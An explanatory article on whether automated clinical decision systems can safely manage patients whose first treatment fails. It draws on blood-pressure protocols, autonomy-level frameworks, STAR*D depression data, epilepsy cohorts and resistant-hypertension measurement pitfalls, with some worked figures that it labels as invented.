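# Can automated clinical systems manage patients whose first treatment fails?

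## Clinical decision systems, first-line treatment and handover

A clinical decision system is software that uses facts about a patient to produce a recommendation or order about their care. Researchers built the first ones in the 1970s, and for years they stayed mostly in universities. Many now run inside hospitals' electronic health records. The classic type is the clinical decision support system, which *An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes as software that matches a patient's characteristics against a computerized store of medical knowledge and shows the result to a clinician, who decides. An autonomous system carries out a decision without a clinician approving that case.

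For most common conditions, a guideline names a first-line treatment, the one to try first, and many patients do well on it. Choosing the next treatment for the rest is harder, because someone has to work out why the first one failed. Whether software can make this second decision, or a physician must, is hard to discuss without a few terms that people in the field use loosely.

### From guideline to software

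A clinical guideline is a document in which a panel of experts weighs the evidence and recommends treatments. It is mostly prose and leaves the reader some choice, for example among several suitable drug classes and within a range of doses. A protocol is a written sequence of treatment steps, with the conditions for moving from one to the next, and it leaves little of this choice. The World Health Organization (WHO) offers health ministries a tool for drafting a protocol for high blood pressure. WHO's *HEARTS* advises them to list fewer drug classes and fewer drugs, and to be more specific about which drugs and doses to use. *Bangladesh HEARTS* (Jubayer, Ahsan-uz-Zaman and colleagues, 2026) describes how an expert committee drafted that country's national protocol and a technical committee approved it. By May 2026 the programme built on the protocol had reached 320 public health centres.

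Such a protocol can fit on a poster. The *Hypertension Management Protocol* (2025) from Resolve to Save Lives, a New York health organization that supports these programmes, has five steps. An adult starts on 5 mg of amlodipine a day if their blood pressure stays at or above 140 systolic (when the heart beats) or 90 diastolic (between beats). If it is still high at a review one to four weeks later, the dose goes up to 10 mg. If it remains high at the next two reviews, the health worker adds losartan and then hydrochlorothiazide. If it is still high on all three drugs, the health worker checks that the patient has been taking them regularly and correctly, and if so refers the patient to a specialist.

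Turning clinical practice guidelines (CPGs) into software takes further work. *Levels of knowledge representation for CPG*, from the US government's eCQI Resource Center, describes four levels: narrative text, semi-structured text that a clinical expert can interpret, structured text that a machine can read, and code that a computer can run on a particular patient's data. *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, from the health data standards body HL7, treats these levels as points on a continuum.

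In an executable system, the second step of the poster works roughly like this. A nurse enters a reading of 152/94 for a patient who has taken amlodipine 5 mg for four weeks. The program checks which step the patient is on, whether enough time has passed, and whether either number reaches its threshold. Both numbers do, and the program outputs amlodipine 10 mg with a review in four weeks.

That part is easy to code, but other lines on the same poster are not. "Elderly, fragile" patients start on 2.5 mg, but the poster gives no age cutoff or test of fragility. A nurse can look at the patient, but a programmer has to choose a numerical cutoff or add a box for the nurse to tick. The poster also rules out losartan for women of childbearing age who are not on effective contraception. If the contraception field is blank, the program needs a default, and choosing it is a clinical decision.

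Programmes differ in how much of this they automate. The phone app in Bangladesh records readings, prescriptions and visit dates, and staff apply the protocol themselves. *Home and Online Management and Evaluation of Blood Pressure (HOME BP)* describes a British trial in which software recommended drug changes. The prescriber and patient agreed on three possible changes in advance. When the patient's average home reading stayed above target for two months running, the software emailed both of them to recommend a change, and the prescriber then made it or gave reasons for not doing so. If a reading was above 180/110, or below 100 systolic, and remained so after five minutes, the software alerted staff and advised the patient to see the prescriber within three days.

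### First-line treatment and what follows it

According to the *first-line therapy* entry in the National Cancer Institute's dictionary of cancer terms, another treatment may be added or substituted if the first does not cure the disease or causes severe side effects. The *second-line therapy* entry also covers cases where the first treatment worked and then stopped working.

Clinicians can judge that a drug has failed only after an adequate trial, meaning a sufficient dose taken for long enough. Specialties define this differently. For epilepsy, *Diagnosis and Surgical Treatment of Drug-Resistant Epilepsy* requires a drug that suits the seizure type, at a dose as high as the patient can tolerate. For depression, *Episode-wide Maudsley staging in treatment-resistant depression* counts any antidepressant taken for at least four weeks at the minimum recommended dose. Depression experts also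 disagree among themselves. In a Greek consensus exercise, *Treatment-resistant or difficult-to-treat depression*, four of the five clinicians wanted the highest dose on the label unless side effects or genetics ruled it out, and their answers on duration ranged from under four weeks to six. The designers of an automated system have to choose among these definitions, and their choice changes which patients' treatment counts as having failed.

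An automated system also needs a definition of success. *Evolving Definitions of Mental Illness and Wellness* gives the usual terms for depression: response is a clinically significant reduction in symptoms, remission is their virtual absence, and relapse is their return after remission. *A prospective cohort study of depression (PROUD) in China* uses the Hamilton scale, on which a higher score means worse depression, and counts a fall of at least half as a response and a score of 7 or less as remission. A patient whose score drops from 24 to 11, a fall of 54%, has responded but is not in remission. A program set to aim for remission would change this patient's treatment after some weeks, while one set to aim for response would not.

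These terms don't transfer well between conditions. *The relevance of phenotypic definition in treatment resistant forms*, a 2026 review, notes that psychiatry took them largely from fields such as oncology, where the absence of disease is easier to establish, and that many people with depression have symptoms that rise and fall for years. High blood pressure has no remission in this sense, and readings are simply above or below a target. In epilepsy, the goal is a seizure-free period of one year or three times the longest previous gap between seizures, whichever is longer. However good the software, a patient whose longest gap was six months must go eighteen months without a seizure before the drug can be called a success.

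Intolerance is another separate category. The patient stops the drug because of side effects, perhaps before it had a chance to work, and the epilepsy text would not necessarily count that as a failure of the drug. *Prognosis of people with focal epilepsy treated with anti-seizure medications (ASMs)* distinguishes more broadly between stopping a drug, continuing to have seizures, and having a disease that resists treatment. People can stop because of cost or supply, and seizures can continue because the dose was too low. A record containing only "drug discontinued" does not distinguish between these situations.

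A patient is off-protocol when the protocol's next step does not fit them, either because treatment has failed or because they differ from the people its writers had in mind. Someone whose blood pressure stays high on amlodipine 5 mg is still on protocol, because step two covers that case. Off-protocol patients include someone whose pressure stays high on all three drugs and a pregnant woman whose next step is losartan. The size of the group varies a good deal by condition.

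### Two meanings of "escalation"

Writers on this subject use "escalation" for two different events. In *Financial implications of protocol-based hypertension treatment*, on drug costs in India, "five-step escalation approach" refers to higher doses and added drugs. In *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) account of a workshop on autonomous care, software "escalates" an out-of-range reading to a person, who then has to deal with it. "Step-up" is a clearer word for a move to a higher dose, an added drug or the next treatment, and "handover" is clearer for passing the case to a physician.

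Steps two to four of the blood-pressure poster are step-ups, and step five is a handover. A program that steps up treatment on time can still harm a patient who has not been taking the tablets if nobody finds out why.

### Rules, learned policies and language models

Most existing systems run on fixed rules, according to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*. People write these rules in if-then form, based on guidelines and expert opinion. The blood-pressure program above is a small example. *The Application of Knowledge-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems to Enhance Adherence*, a review of systems for chronic disease, found that most used either lists of logical rules or decision trees, which differ mainly in how they lay out the rules. Anyone can read such a rule and see why the dose changed. However, the rules are slow to write and update, and they allow little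 tailoring to the individual. An off-protocol patient may match no rule, or may match one that should not be applied to them.

A learned policy is a rule for choosing treatments that a computer derives from past patients' records. The computer estimates which treatment tended to precede the best results in patients with similar readings, ages and histories, so nobody has to write a rule such as "if amlodipine fails, add losartan". This could in principle cover patients whom no guideline panel considered. But *Therapy Decision Support Based on Recommender System Methods* describes clinical data as uncertain, mixed in type and full of gaps, and the gaps are likely to be worst for unusual patients. The records also include physicians' mistakes in choosing treatments.

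A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. It can take in a physician's free-form notes or a patient's own account of side effects, whereas a rule needs a value in a field. But it has no list of rules for a reviewer to read, so someone has to test it on unusual patients to learn how it handles them. In one early use, a feasibility study cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* placed a model inside the radiotherapy planning workflow. In a 2026 viewpoint, Dinc describes medical "agents" that plan, act, review their own output and keep a memory across many steps, and argues that humans should oversee them.

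### Who approves the decision

Any of these kinds of software can advise or act, so a separate scale is needed to describe how much authority a system has. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR) in November 2026, proposes five levels. The level names below come from the paper, and the blood-pressure examples are illustrations.

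| Level | Name | Blood-pressure example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The screen shows the patient's recent readings |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The program recommends amlodipine 10 mg |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The program prepares the prescription, and a clinician approves it before it goes out |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The program issues the prescription itself, within set limits |
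| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The program manages the patient's blood pressure for months and adjusts the plan as results arrive |

A level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, not to a product, so the same software could be at A3 for raising amlodipine and at A1 for adding a third drug.

The step from A2 to A3 matters most for off-protocol patients because it ends case-by-case human approval. Suppose a woman is pregnant and her record does not show it. At A2, a clinician reviews her losartan prescription before it goes out, and may know her or ask whether she is pregnant. At A3, nobody reviews it, so she reaches a physician only if the software's checks flag her or she raises a concern herself. The handover rule therefore has to catch patients a clinician might have caught, including those its designers were least likely to foresee.

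This may overrate A2. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, can lead clinicians to approve orders with little review. A clinician who approves two hundred orders in an afternoon is, in practice, working at something close to A3. Liu and Liu therefore require approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* likewise calls for human oversight before high-consequence or irreversible actions, rather than a nominal final review.

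Scales of clinical autonomy use different levels, but they similarly emphasize how much a system can do without a clinician's approval. At the second of PHTI's four levels, a clinician must approve each change. At the third, the software tells patients to change their dose, and clinicians step in only when a reading crosses a safety threshold. In February 2026, PHTI described the third level as limited in practice and the fourth, which has no clinician oversight, as hypothetical. Utah's prescribing pilots are directly relevant to the boundary between these two levels. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also sorts systems mainly by their authority to act, since a very capable system may still need a clinician's approval for everything.

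The proposals differ on whether more autonomy is better. PHTI holds that the full value of the technology depends on reaching its third and fourth levels. That view came from a workshop that included developers and investment firms as well as health systems, academics and federal agencies. Liu and Liu call greater autonomy optional, and the dentistry framework's position is similar. Jia, Evans and Porter (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, suggest using set criteria to decide which cases the software handles alone and which it only helps the clinician with. That sounds sensible for off-protocol patients, though the whole difficulty then lies in choosing the criteria.

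The JMIR scale is a proposal that nobody has validated. Liu and Liu state that their worked examples do not establish reliability or the safety of delegated action. They call for independent evaluation, including tests of whether different assessors would put the same system at the same level.

### What "reliably" has to mean

The American Medical Association published a framework for clinical AI agents on 13 October 2026. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the association asks clinicians to identify the patient population, check that the evidence fits it, and ask what happens if the system fails. A system that reliably manages patients whose first treatment has failed must have a low rate of harmful decisions among off-protocol patients. Average accuracy over all patients is a poor guide to that rate.

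The following numbers are invented. They show how many of 1,000 patients, 900 on protocol and 100 off it, would receive a harmful decision from each decision-maker.

| Invented figures | 900 on-protocol patients | 100 off-protocol patients | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 (1%) | 20 (20%) | 29 (2.9%) |
| System B | 27 (3%) | 5 (5%) | 32 (3.2%) |
| Physicians | 36 (4%) | 12 (12%) | 48 (4.8%) |

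System A has the best overall figure, but it harms more off-protocol patients than the physicians do and four times as many as System B. The overall rate is a weighted average, and nine in ten patients are on protocol, so poor results among the other tenth would change it little.

The tally should include a row for physicians. Participants in the PHTI workshop felt strongly that systems should be compared with the care patients get now, because only about half of patients receive the care that guidelines describe. This comparison is fair, provided the physicians' figure comes from the same off-protocol patients. In the invented tally, System A does better than physicians overall but worse with off-protocol patients, the group that matters here.

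A count of harmful decisions should include leaving a failing treatment in place and keeping a case that a physician should have seen (a missed handover). Evaluators must also count needless handovers, the cases the system could have managed safely, because otherwise a system could get a perfect score by handing over every patient. Someone other than the system must identify the off-protocol patients, because the system would count any it failed to recognize as on-protocol.

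Trials may also have too few off-protocol patients to estimate their rate of harm precisely. With the same one-in-ten share, a trial of 300 patients would include 30 off-protocol patients. Even if none of them were harmed, the true rate could still be close to 10%, the approximate upper 95% confidence limit. The PHTI participants disagreed over whether autonomous systems should start with low-risk or high-risk patients. Starting with low-risk patients is more cautious for the people in the trial, but it would probably yield even fewer off-protocol cases.

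## Which patients fall outside standard protocols, and how many there are

In the invented tally, one patient in ten was off-protocol. That share is too low for depression and epilepsy, where researchers have followed large groups of patients from the first drug onward. A longer protocol covers more patients, but later drugs work for fewer people than the first, so extra steps shrink the off-protocol group less than one might hope. Other patients are off-protocol before treatment starts, for example because a second disease rules out the first drug.

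### Depression

The main evidence on depression comes from STAR*D (Sequenced Treatment Alternatives to Relieve Depression), a publicly funded American trial that enrolled 4,041 adults at 41 clinics. Pigott, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What are the treatment remission, response and extent of improvement rates*, describe it as the largest antidepressant trial of its kind. Its patients had gone to a clinic for help, whereas many trials recruit volunteers through advertisements. Everyone started on citalopram, a common antidepressant. Staff measured symptoms and side effects at each visit, and physicians adjusted the dose with the help of a decision support system. Each treatment step lasted 12 weeks, or up to 14 for patients close to remission. Clinicians then encouraged patients who were not in remission or could not tolerate the treatment to go on to the next step.

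The second step had seven options. Patients could stop citalopram and switch to bupropion, sertraline, venlafaxine or cognitive therapy, or they could keep taking it and add bupropion, buspirone or cognitive therapy. The investigators assigned these at random but let patients rule out options they did not want, and only 21 of the 1,439 people at this step accepted all seven. Those who chose to switch tended to be more severely ill and to have had more side effects than those who chose to add a treatment, so the trial cannot show which strategy is better. At the third step, patients switched to mirtazapine or nortriptyline, or added lithium or a thyroid hormone. The options at the fourth were either tranylcypromine or a combination of venlafaxine and mirtazapine.

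In 2006 the investigators reported remission rates of 36.8%, 30.6%, 13.7% and 13.0% for the four steps. The table applies those rates, step by step, to 1,000 patients. This assumes that none of the 1,000 drop out, and that the people who left the trial would have remitted at the same rates as those who stayed.

| Step | Patients starting | Remission rate | Reach remission | Not in remission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
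| 1 | 1,000 | 36.8% | 368 | 632 |
| 2 | 632 | 30.6% | 193 | 439 |
| 3 | 439 | 13.7% | 60 | 379 |
| 4 | 379 | 13.0% | 49 | 330 |

A protocol with one drug would leave 632 of these patients without a next step, and a protocol with two steps would leave 439. The third and fourth steps together help another 109, but patients who need both spend about six more months in treatment. In total, 670 reach remission. This is where the 67% figure comes from, which became widely accepted in psychiatry but is often cited without the assumption about dropouts.

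Many of the trial's patients dropped out. Pigott and colleagues reanalyzed the patient-level data using the rules in the trial's original plan. They measured remission on the Hamilton scale, which assessors had scored by telephone without knowing the patient's stage of treatment. The 2006 summary had used a questionnaire that patients filled in at the clinic. Pigott and colleagues counted anyone without a final Hamilton score as not in remission. They also excluded 931 people without a high enough starting Hamilton score from these assessors, including 99 whose scores already indicated remission.

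By this count, the four remission rates were 25.5%, 21.3%, 13.2% and 10.4%. Of 3,110 patients, 1,089 (35.0%) had a recorded remission. When Pigott and colleagues used the questionnaire to fill in missing Hamilton scores, the figure rose to 41.3%.

By a rough estimate, dropouts account for most of the gap between 35% and 67%. Running the reanalysis's own rates through the table above, with nobody leaving, gives 544 remissions per 1,000 patients, or 612 if the questionnaire fills in the missing scores. So the two teams are not very far apart on how often each step worked, and differ mainly over how to count the people who left. Pigott and colleagues count patients who left while still unwell as never having recovered, while the original investigators assume those patients would have recovered as often as the ones who stayed.

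In their reply, *Rejecting the Accusation of a Violated STAR\*D Protocol* (Psychiatric Times), the investigators call this the largest source of disagreement. They add that the cumulative figure was never part of the planned analysis, that they chose the questionnaire because it covered more patients, and that removing more than 900 people biased the reanalysis downwards. They also call 35% implausible because the first step alone produced 28% on the Hamilton scale, so the other three steps combined would have added only seven percentage points.

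This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a low total is expected when so many patients leave. Only 1,134 of the 3,110 patients in the reanalysis began a second step. Of these, 241 reached remission, which is 21% of those who tried the second step but less than 8% of those who started the trial.

The lower figure is probably the better guide to what a protocol achieves in practice, because software, like clinicians, cannot treat people who have stopped attending, unless it keeps more of them in treatment. The higher figure is useful for deciding whether a third or fourth treatment is worth trying in someone who does stay. The trial had no placebo group, so it cannot show how many people would have recovered anyway. Clinicians still learn which patients need these later steps mostly by trying the earlier ones first, though researchers are building models to predict it.

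Remission after a second treatment is often short. *Restoring STAR\*D* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from the same group, followed the 441 patients who had added bupropion or buspirone to citalopram. About a quarter reached remission, but only 5% to 11% of all 441 reached it and kept it for twelve months, depending on how missing scores are handled. *Care pathways, prescribing practices and treatment outcomes in major depressive disorder*, a population-based study of routine records, found a recorded remission in 42% of patients with depression, compared with 13% of those whose depression was treatment-resistant.

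### Epilepsy

Epilepsy records are easier to interpret because seizures are easier to count than changes in mood. In *Early Identification of Refractory Epilepsy*, Kwan and Brodie (2000) followed 525 patients who began treatment at one Glasgow hospital between 1984 and 1997. Of the 470 who had never taken an epilepsy drug, 222 (47%) went at least a year without seizures on their first drug. Another 67 did so on a second or third drug, and 12 on two drugs together.

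*Staged approach to epilepsy management* (2002) breaks down the middle group by drug. Of the 470 patients, 13% became seizure-free on the second drug and only 1% on the third. The second drug therefore worked for roughly a quarter of the people whose first drug had failed, and later drugs rarely worked.

Kwan and Brodie also recorded why the first drug had failed, and the reason mattered a great deal. The last row of the table was calculated by subtraction from their total.

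| Why the first drug failed | Patients | Later became seizure-free |
|---|---|---|
| It did not control the seizures | 113 | 12 (11%) |
| Intolerable side effects | 69 | 28 (41%) |
| An unpredictable reaction, such as a rash or liver damage | 29 | 16 (55%) |
| Other reasons, such as planning a pregnancy | 37 | 23 (62%) |
| All | 248 | 79 (32%) |

Patients whose first treatment caused a rash were five times as likely to succeed with later treatment as patients whose seizures continued. Both groups have "failed first-line treatment", and a protocol that sends them to the same second step does not account for this difference.

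Seizure-free rates decline more gradually in other cohorts. Schiller and colleagues followed 478 patients at a clinic in Haifa. For this group, HealthDay reports seizure-free rates of 61.8% on a first drug, 41.7% after one failure, 16.6% after two to five failures and zero after six or seven.

A task force of the International League Against Epilepsy, the field's professional body, defined drug-resistant epilepsy as the failure of two drug regimens to bring lasting freedom from seizures (Kwan, Arzimanoglou and colleagues, 2009, *Definition of drug resistant epilepsy*). Only adequate trials of suitable, tolerated drugs count, so a drug that a patient stops early because of side effects does not. A seizure after missed doses does not count as a failure, but a seizure after a bad night's sleep generally does.

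Meeting the definition should prompt a full review of the diagnosis and treatment, preferably at a specialist centre. This is one of the few handover rules in medicine that specify a number. The task force presents the rule as a hypothesis to test and warns that the label holds only at the time of assessment. Some patients who meet the definition later become seizure-free on another drug. Resistant hypertension is a comparable category for high blood pressure, but missed tablets and misleading readings make the counting harder.

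Newer drugs have hardly changed the size of the group. Chen, Brodie and colleagues (2017), in *Treatment Outcomes in Patients With Newly Diagnosed Epilepsy*, extended the Glasgow work to 30 years and found the seizure-free rate virtually unchanged. The cohort had grown to 1,795 people who started treatment between 1982 and 2012, according to Epigraph's *New AEDs have not improved overall outcomes* (2018). By the end of that period, more than 15 new drugs had become available.

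HealthDay's *More Than a Third of Patients Do Not Respond to Antiepileptics* (2017) reports that 63.7% of patients had been seizure-free for the previous year, and that 89.9% of those patients achieved control on their first or second regimen. Out of every 100 patients, about 57 achieved control within two regimens, 6 needed more than two, and 36 were still having seizures.

The neurologist W. Allen Hauser, whom Greb quotes in *Neurology Reviews*, noted that William Gowers had reported a similar result in 1881, having failed to control seizures in 36% of the patients he treated with bromide. Hauser wondered whether seizures can initially be controlled in at most two-thirds of patients, though he thought such a limit biologically unlikely. The similarity may be partly coincidence, because diagnosis has changed so much since 1881.

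The share of patients with drug-resistant epilepsy varies between studies and is not always a third. In *Response to subsequent antiseizure medications after first antiseizure medication failure*, a study of another newly diagnosed group, 88.0% of patients became seizure-free for a year, and only 16.6% met the League's definition of drug resistance. Patients' chances depended heavily on the age at which their epilepsy began. The results also depended on what counted as a drug trial. Counting only adequate trials, for the same patients and seizures, raised the share who succeeded on a "first" drug from 67.1% to 75.4% and lowered the share who needed a "second" from 12.9% to 8.3%.

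### Patients unlike those in the trials

The patients discussed so far were all treated in a study, but the trials behind a protocol often exclude many ordinary patients. STAR*D helps show how many, because it deliberately enrolled people with other illnesses. Its patients had an average of 2.5 other medical conditions, and more than half had at least two additional psychiatric disorders. Pigott and colleagues cite a later analysis in which the STAR*D investigators estimated that most antidepressant trials would have excluded 77.8% of these patients because they had two or more medical conditions, more than one additional psychiatric disorder, or an episode of depression lasting over two years.

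These patients also did worse. Pigott and colleagues found that 25.5% reached remission on citalopram, compared with 48.4% in comparable open-label trials, in which patients and clinicians knew which drug the patient was taking. Some of the difference may come from how each study handled missing scores rather than from the patients' other illnesses.

In the trial's planning papers, three experienced practitioners used published trials to estimate how patients would fare over the four steps. Their final estimates were that 73.8% would do well enough to enter follow-up care and 20.7% would drop out. The actual figures were 45.6% and 53.7%. The practitioners knew the disease and the study's design well, but they were still far too optimistic when they generalized from the selected patients in published trials to ordinary ones. Anyone who uses published trials to set the expected success rate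 of an automated protocol is likely to make the same mistake.

Evidence is most limited for patients who have already had several treatments. According to *Clinical research challenges posed by difficult-to-treat depression*, researchers often exclude these patients from trials. Even trials in treatment-resistant depression tend to limit the number of failed treatments or the length of the current episode, because investigators expect poor results beyond those limits.

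Even inclusive trials leave out some groups. STAR*D, for example, excluded pregnant and breastfeeding women. Pregnancy also takes some patients off a protocol partway through. Planning a pregnancy was among the reasons patients in Glasgow stopped taking a first drug that might have been working.

Kidney disease, frailty and other medicines cause a different problem because they change the effect of a dose. Kwan and colleagues chose not to set an effective dose range for each epilepsy drug, partly because age, kidney or liver impairment and other drugs can alter how fast the body clears it. A standard dose can build up in a patient with failing kidneys, or be too weak for a patient taking another medicine that speeds its removal. The second patient's record will show a full dose and a poor result.

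Older patients most often fall outside a protocol because they have several diseases at once. This is a difficult problem because no single guideline looks wrong. *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases* (Boyd et al., 2005) describes a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Following the guideline for each disease would have put her on twelve drugs and a demanding routine of diet, exercise and monitoring. Some of the treatments could have interacted with each other or worsened another of her conditions.

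If a clinic ran five separate programs for this woman, one per disease, she would fit the protocol in each. But none of the five would have a rule for her combination of diseases.

### How uncommon exceptions add up

Together, these exceptions can affect a large share of patients, even if each is so uncommon that a designer might reasonably decide not to delay a launch for it. Suppose there are five exceptions, such as kidney disease, frailty, an interacting drug, an earlier bad reaction and a second disease that conflicts with the treatment. If each affects 10% of patients, and having one doesn't change the chance of having another, the chance that a patient has none of them is 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so about 41% of patients have at least one.

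The 10% figure is invented, and independence is the less realistic of the two assumptions because kidney disease, frailty and long lists of medicines tend to occur in the same people. In STAR*D, too, patients who needed more treatment steps tended to have more psychiatric and medical disorders alongside their depression.

If exceptions cluster in the same patients, fewer patients have at least one. At the extreme, the same 10% of patients have all five, so only 10% have any exception. Partial clustering is more plausible. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients are older and sicker and have a 30% chance of each exception, while the other 800 have a 5% chance. Each exception still affects 10% of patients overall.

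| Patients per 1,000 with | At least one exception | Two or more | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent exceptions | 410 | 81 | 9 |
| Partly clustered exceptions | 347 | 112 | 34 |
| All exceptions in the same people | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Partial clustering removes about 60 people from the off-protocol group and nearly quadruples the number with three or more exceptions. The easy patients are easier to identify because more of them have no exceptions. But the rest are harder to treat, because combining a rule for kidney disease with a rule for frailty does not produce a rule for a frail patient with kidney disease. Five exceptions can form 26 combinations of two or more, and few trials will have enough patients with any one combination to determine what works.

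Exceptions can also overlap less than chance would predict. Pregnancy and old-age frailty, for example, almost never occur together. If no patient had more than one of the five exceptions, the affected share would be at its maximum, 50%.

### Why a patient leaves the protocol

The Glasgow figures are a reason to sort off-protocol patients by why the next step does not fit them, since this affects both what to do and how likely it is to work. Five reasons cover most of the cases above.

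| Reason | Example | What the next decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No response | Seizures continue after an adequate trial | Whether another drug is likely to do better, or another kind of treatment |
| Intolerance | A rash or liver damage on the first drug | Which alternatives carry the same risk |
| Conflicting conditions | A pregnant patient whose next step is losartan | What the treatment does to the rest of the patient's health |
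| Wrong diagnosis | Ethosuximide, an epilepsy drug, for a seizure type it does not usually suit | Which disease the patient has, and so which protocol applies |
| Circumstances | The patient cannot afford the drug or get to the clinic | Cost, supply, travel and what the patient is willing to do |

Of the 248 patients in Glasgow whose first drug failed, 113 did not respond to it and 98 could not tolerate it. The other 37 had various reasons, including pregnancy plans and changes of mind. This study can't be used to estimate how often the diagnosis was wrong, because Kwan and Brodie excluded 22 patients whose diagnosis was uncertain or who persistently failed to take their drugs. Another 74 never returned after starting the first drug, for unknown reasons. An automated system would have to handle patients from all of these groups, including those who were excluded or never returned.

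The reasons also become known at different times. Software can check for pregnancy or kidney disease before the first prescription, if someone has recorded it. Intolerance usually becomes apparent within days or weeks, often because the patient complains. It takes longer to establish that a patient isn't responding to a drug, and a wrong diagnosis can look the same for years, because a drug for the wrong disease will usually fail at any dose.

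A program can misread a patient's circumstances just as easily. A woman may halve her tablets because she can't afford more until payday, but the program records only that her blood pressure has not come down on the prescribed dose.

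## Telling real treatment failure from apparent failure

A program that follows its protocol would probably give that woman a higher dose or another drug, although she is taking only half of what she has already been prescribed. Her case is an apparent failure, meaning a poor result caused by something other than the drug not working. True resistance is a poor result that persists after an adequate trial, once someone has ruled out other causes. The readings in the record can look the same in both cases.

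Resistant hypertension is high blood pressure that several drugs together do not control. It is useful for studying this problem because researchers have counted how often apparent cases turn out to be something else. *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure in Adults* (Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2025), issued jointly by thirteen medical organizations, gives the current American definition. Patients have resistant hypertension if their blood pressure does not fall below 130/80 on three drugs that work in different ways, at the highest doses they can tolerate. One of the three must be a diuretic, which makes the kidneys pass more salt and water. Patients who need four or more drugs to get below 130/80 also count. By this definition, 8.5% to 20% of American adults with high blood pressure have resistant hypertension. Their risk of heart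 attack, stroke, kidney failure and cardiovascular death is at least 50% higher than that of other people with high blood pressure.

A program can make mistakes with either half of this definition. Someone at 134/82 on three drugs is above the American goal but below the 140/90 threshold in the Resolve to Save Lives protocol, so only a program using the American goal would record a treatment failure. Someone at 124/76 on four drugs counts as "resistant" even though their blood pressure is controlled, and a handover rule based only on that label would send them to a specialist too.

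Before diagnosing resistant hypertension, clinicians have to rule out what the guideline calls pseudoresistance: faulty measurement, blood pressure that is normal outside the clinic, missed doses, and medicines that interfere with treatment. They also look for other diseases that raise blood pressure. Software can do some of this work without a clinician.

| Check | From the record | By asking the patient | By a test or examination |
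|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement technique | Missing repeat readings, suspiciously round numbers | Whether they sat and rested first | Correct cuff and a validated device |
| Readings outside the clinic | Only readings already sent in | Home readings, if they have a monitor | 24-hour monitoring |
| Missed doses | Gaps between refills | Yes, but answers are unreliable | Urine or blood test |
| Dose and combination | Yes | Why a dose is low | Seldom needed |
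| Interfering substances | Prescribed drugs only | Yes, for anything bought without a prescription | Seldom needed |
| Secondary causes | Clues, such as low potassium | Symptoms, such as snoring | Blood tests, sleep studies, scans |

### Why one high reading misleads a rule

Jones and colleagues warn that technical errors in measuring blood pressure are common and can come from the patient's position, the room or the equipment. They recommend regular staff training, ideally with a competency check every six to twelve months. A program receives only the systolic and diastolic values. It can require a nurse to confirm the cuff size and a period of rest before it acts, but a ticked box is weak evidence that the patient rested. It also needs a record of which device took the reading, because the guideline advises against smartwatches and other cuffless monitors.

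Blood pressure readings also vary by chance, even when the technique is perfect. Jones and colleagues consider a single reading inadequate for a clinical decision and suggest averaging at least two readings on at least two occasions. The simple program described earlier, which doubled a patient's amlodipine after one reading of 152/94, would not meet this standard.

Suppose a patient's true systolic blood pressure averages 132 mmHg, and single readings vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10. About 21% of readings will be 140 or higher. Over four reviews with one reading each, the chance of at least one high reading is 1 − 0.79^4, or about 61%, so a program that intensifies treatment after any high reading would probably do so for this patient, whose true average is below the 140 threshold. If the program averages four independent readings at each review, the standard deviation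 falls to 5, and the chance of a false alarm drops to about 5% per review and 20% over four reviews.

Regression to the mean adds a second error. An unusually high reading is usually part real and part chance, and the chance part tends not to repeat. Suppose true pressures in a clinic average 135 and vary between patients with a standard deviation of 10, the same as the standard deviation of repeated readings in one patient. Real differences then account for half the variance in single readings. For a patient who reads 155, the best estimate of true pressure is 135 + 0.5 × (155 − 135), or 145. On average, such a patient's next reading will be 145 even if treatment stays the same.

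If the program added a drug after the reading of 155, it would record a fall of 10 and attribute it to the drug. So the same high reading can trigger the addition of an unnecessary drug and then make that drug look effective, and the patient may stay on it for years.

### Normal pressure outside the clinic

Some people's blood pressure rises when a clinician measures it, which is called the white-coat effect. Averaging clinic readings does not remove the effect, because it raises all of them. Clinicians usually check for it with ambulatory monitoring, in which the patient wears an automatic cuff that takes readings through the day and night.

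*Clinical features of 8295 patients with resistant hypertension* (de la Sierra et al., 2011) used a Spanish registry of 68,045 treated patients who had undergone ambulatory blood pressure monitoring. In the clinic, 8,295 of them (12.2%) had readings of at least 140/90 on three or more drugs, including a diuretic. Of these, 37.5% had normal ambulatory pressure. Their treatment was working, so adding another drug would be a mistake, though some may have needed every drug they were already taking. NEJM Clinician notes that the developer of a monitoring platform funded the registry. That company benefits if doctors distrust clinic readings, but the monitoring results are hard to dispute.

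Software can't reliably pick out the 37.5% from their records alone; it needs the results of monitoring. The truly resistant patients were younger, more often male, and more likely to smoke or have diabetes or organ damage, but de la Sierra and colleagues found these associations too weak to replace monitoring.

The 37.5% does not apply to everyone either. *An Update on Refractory Hypertension* covers patients whose blood pressure stays high on five or more drugs. In one clinic's study of such patients, only 2 of 31 had a white-coat effect. All 31 had been above 135/85 at three consecutive visits, which may have excluded many patients with a white-coat effect.

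Clinic readings can also be falsely reassuring. In *Prevalence of resistant hypertension and associated factors for blood pressure control status*, a study of 1,230 treated Korean patients, 14.1% had a daytime white-coat effect, while 16.9% had the reverse: normal pressure in the clinic but high pressure outside it. A program that orders monitoring only after a high clinic reading will miss the second group, whose treatment appears to be working.

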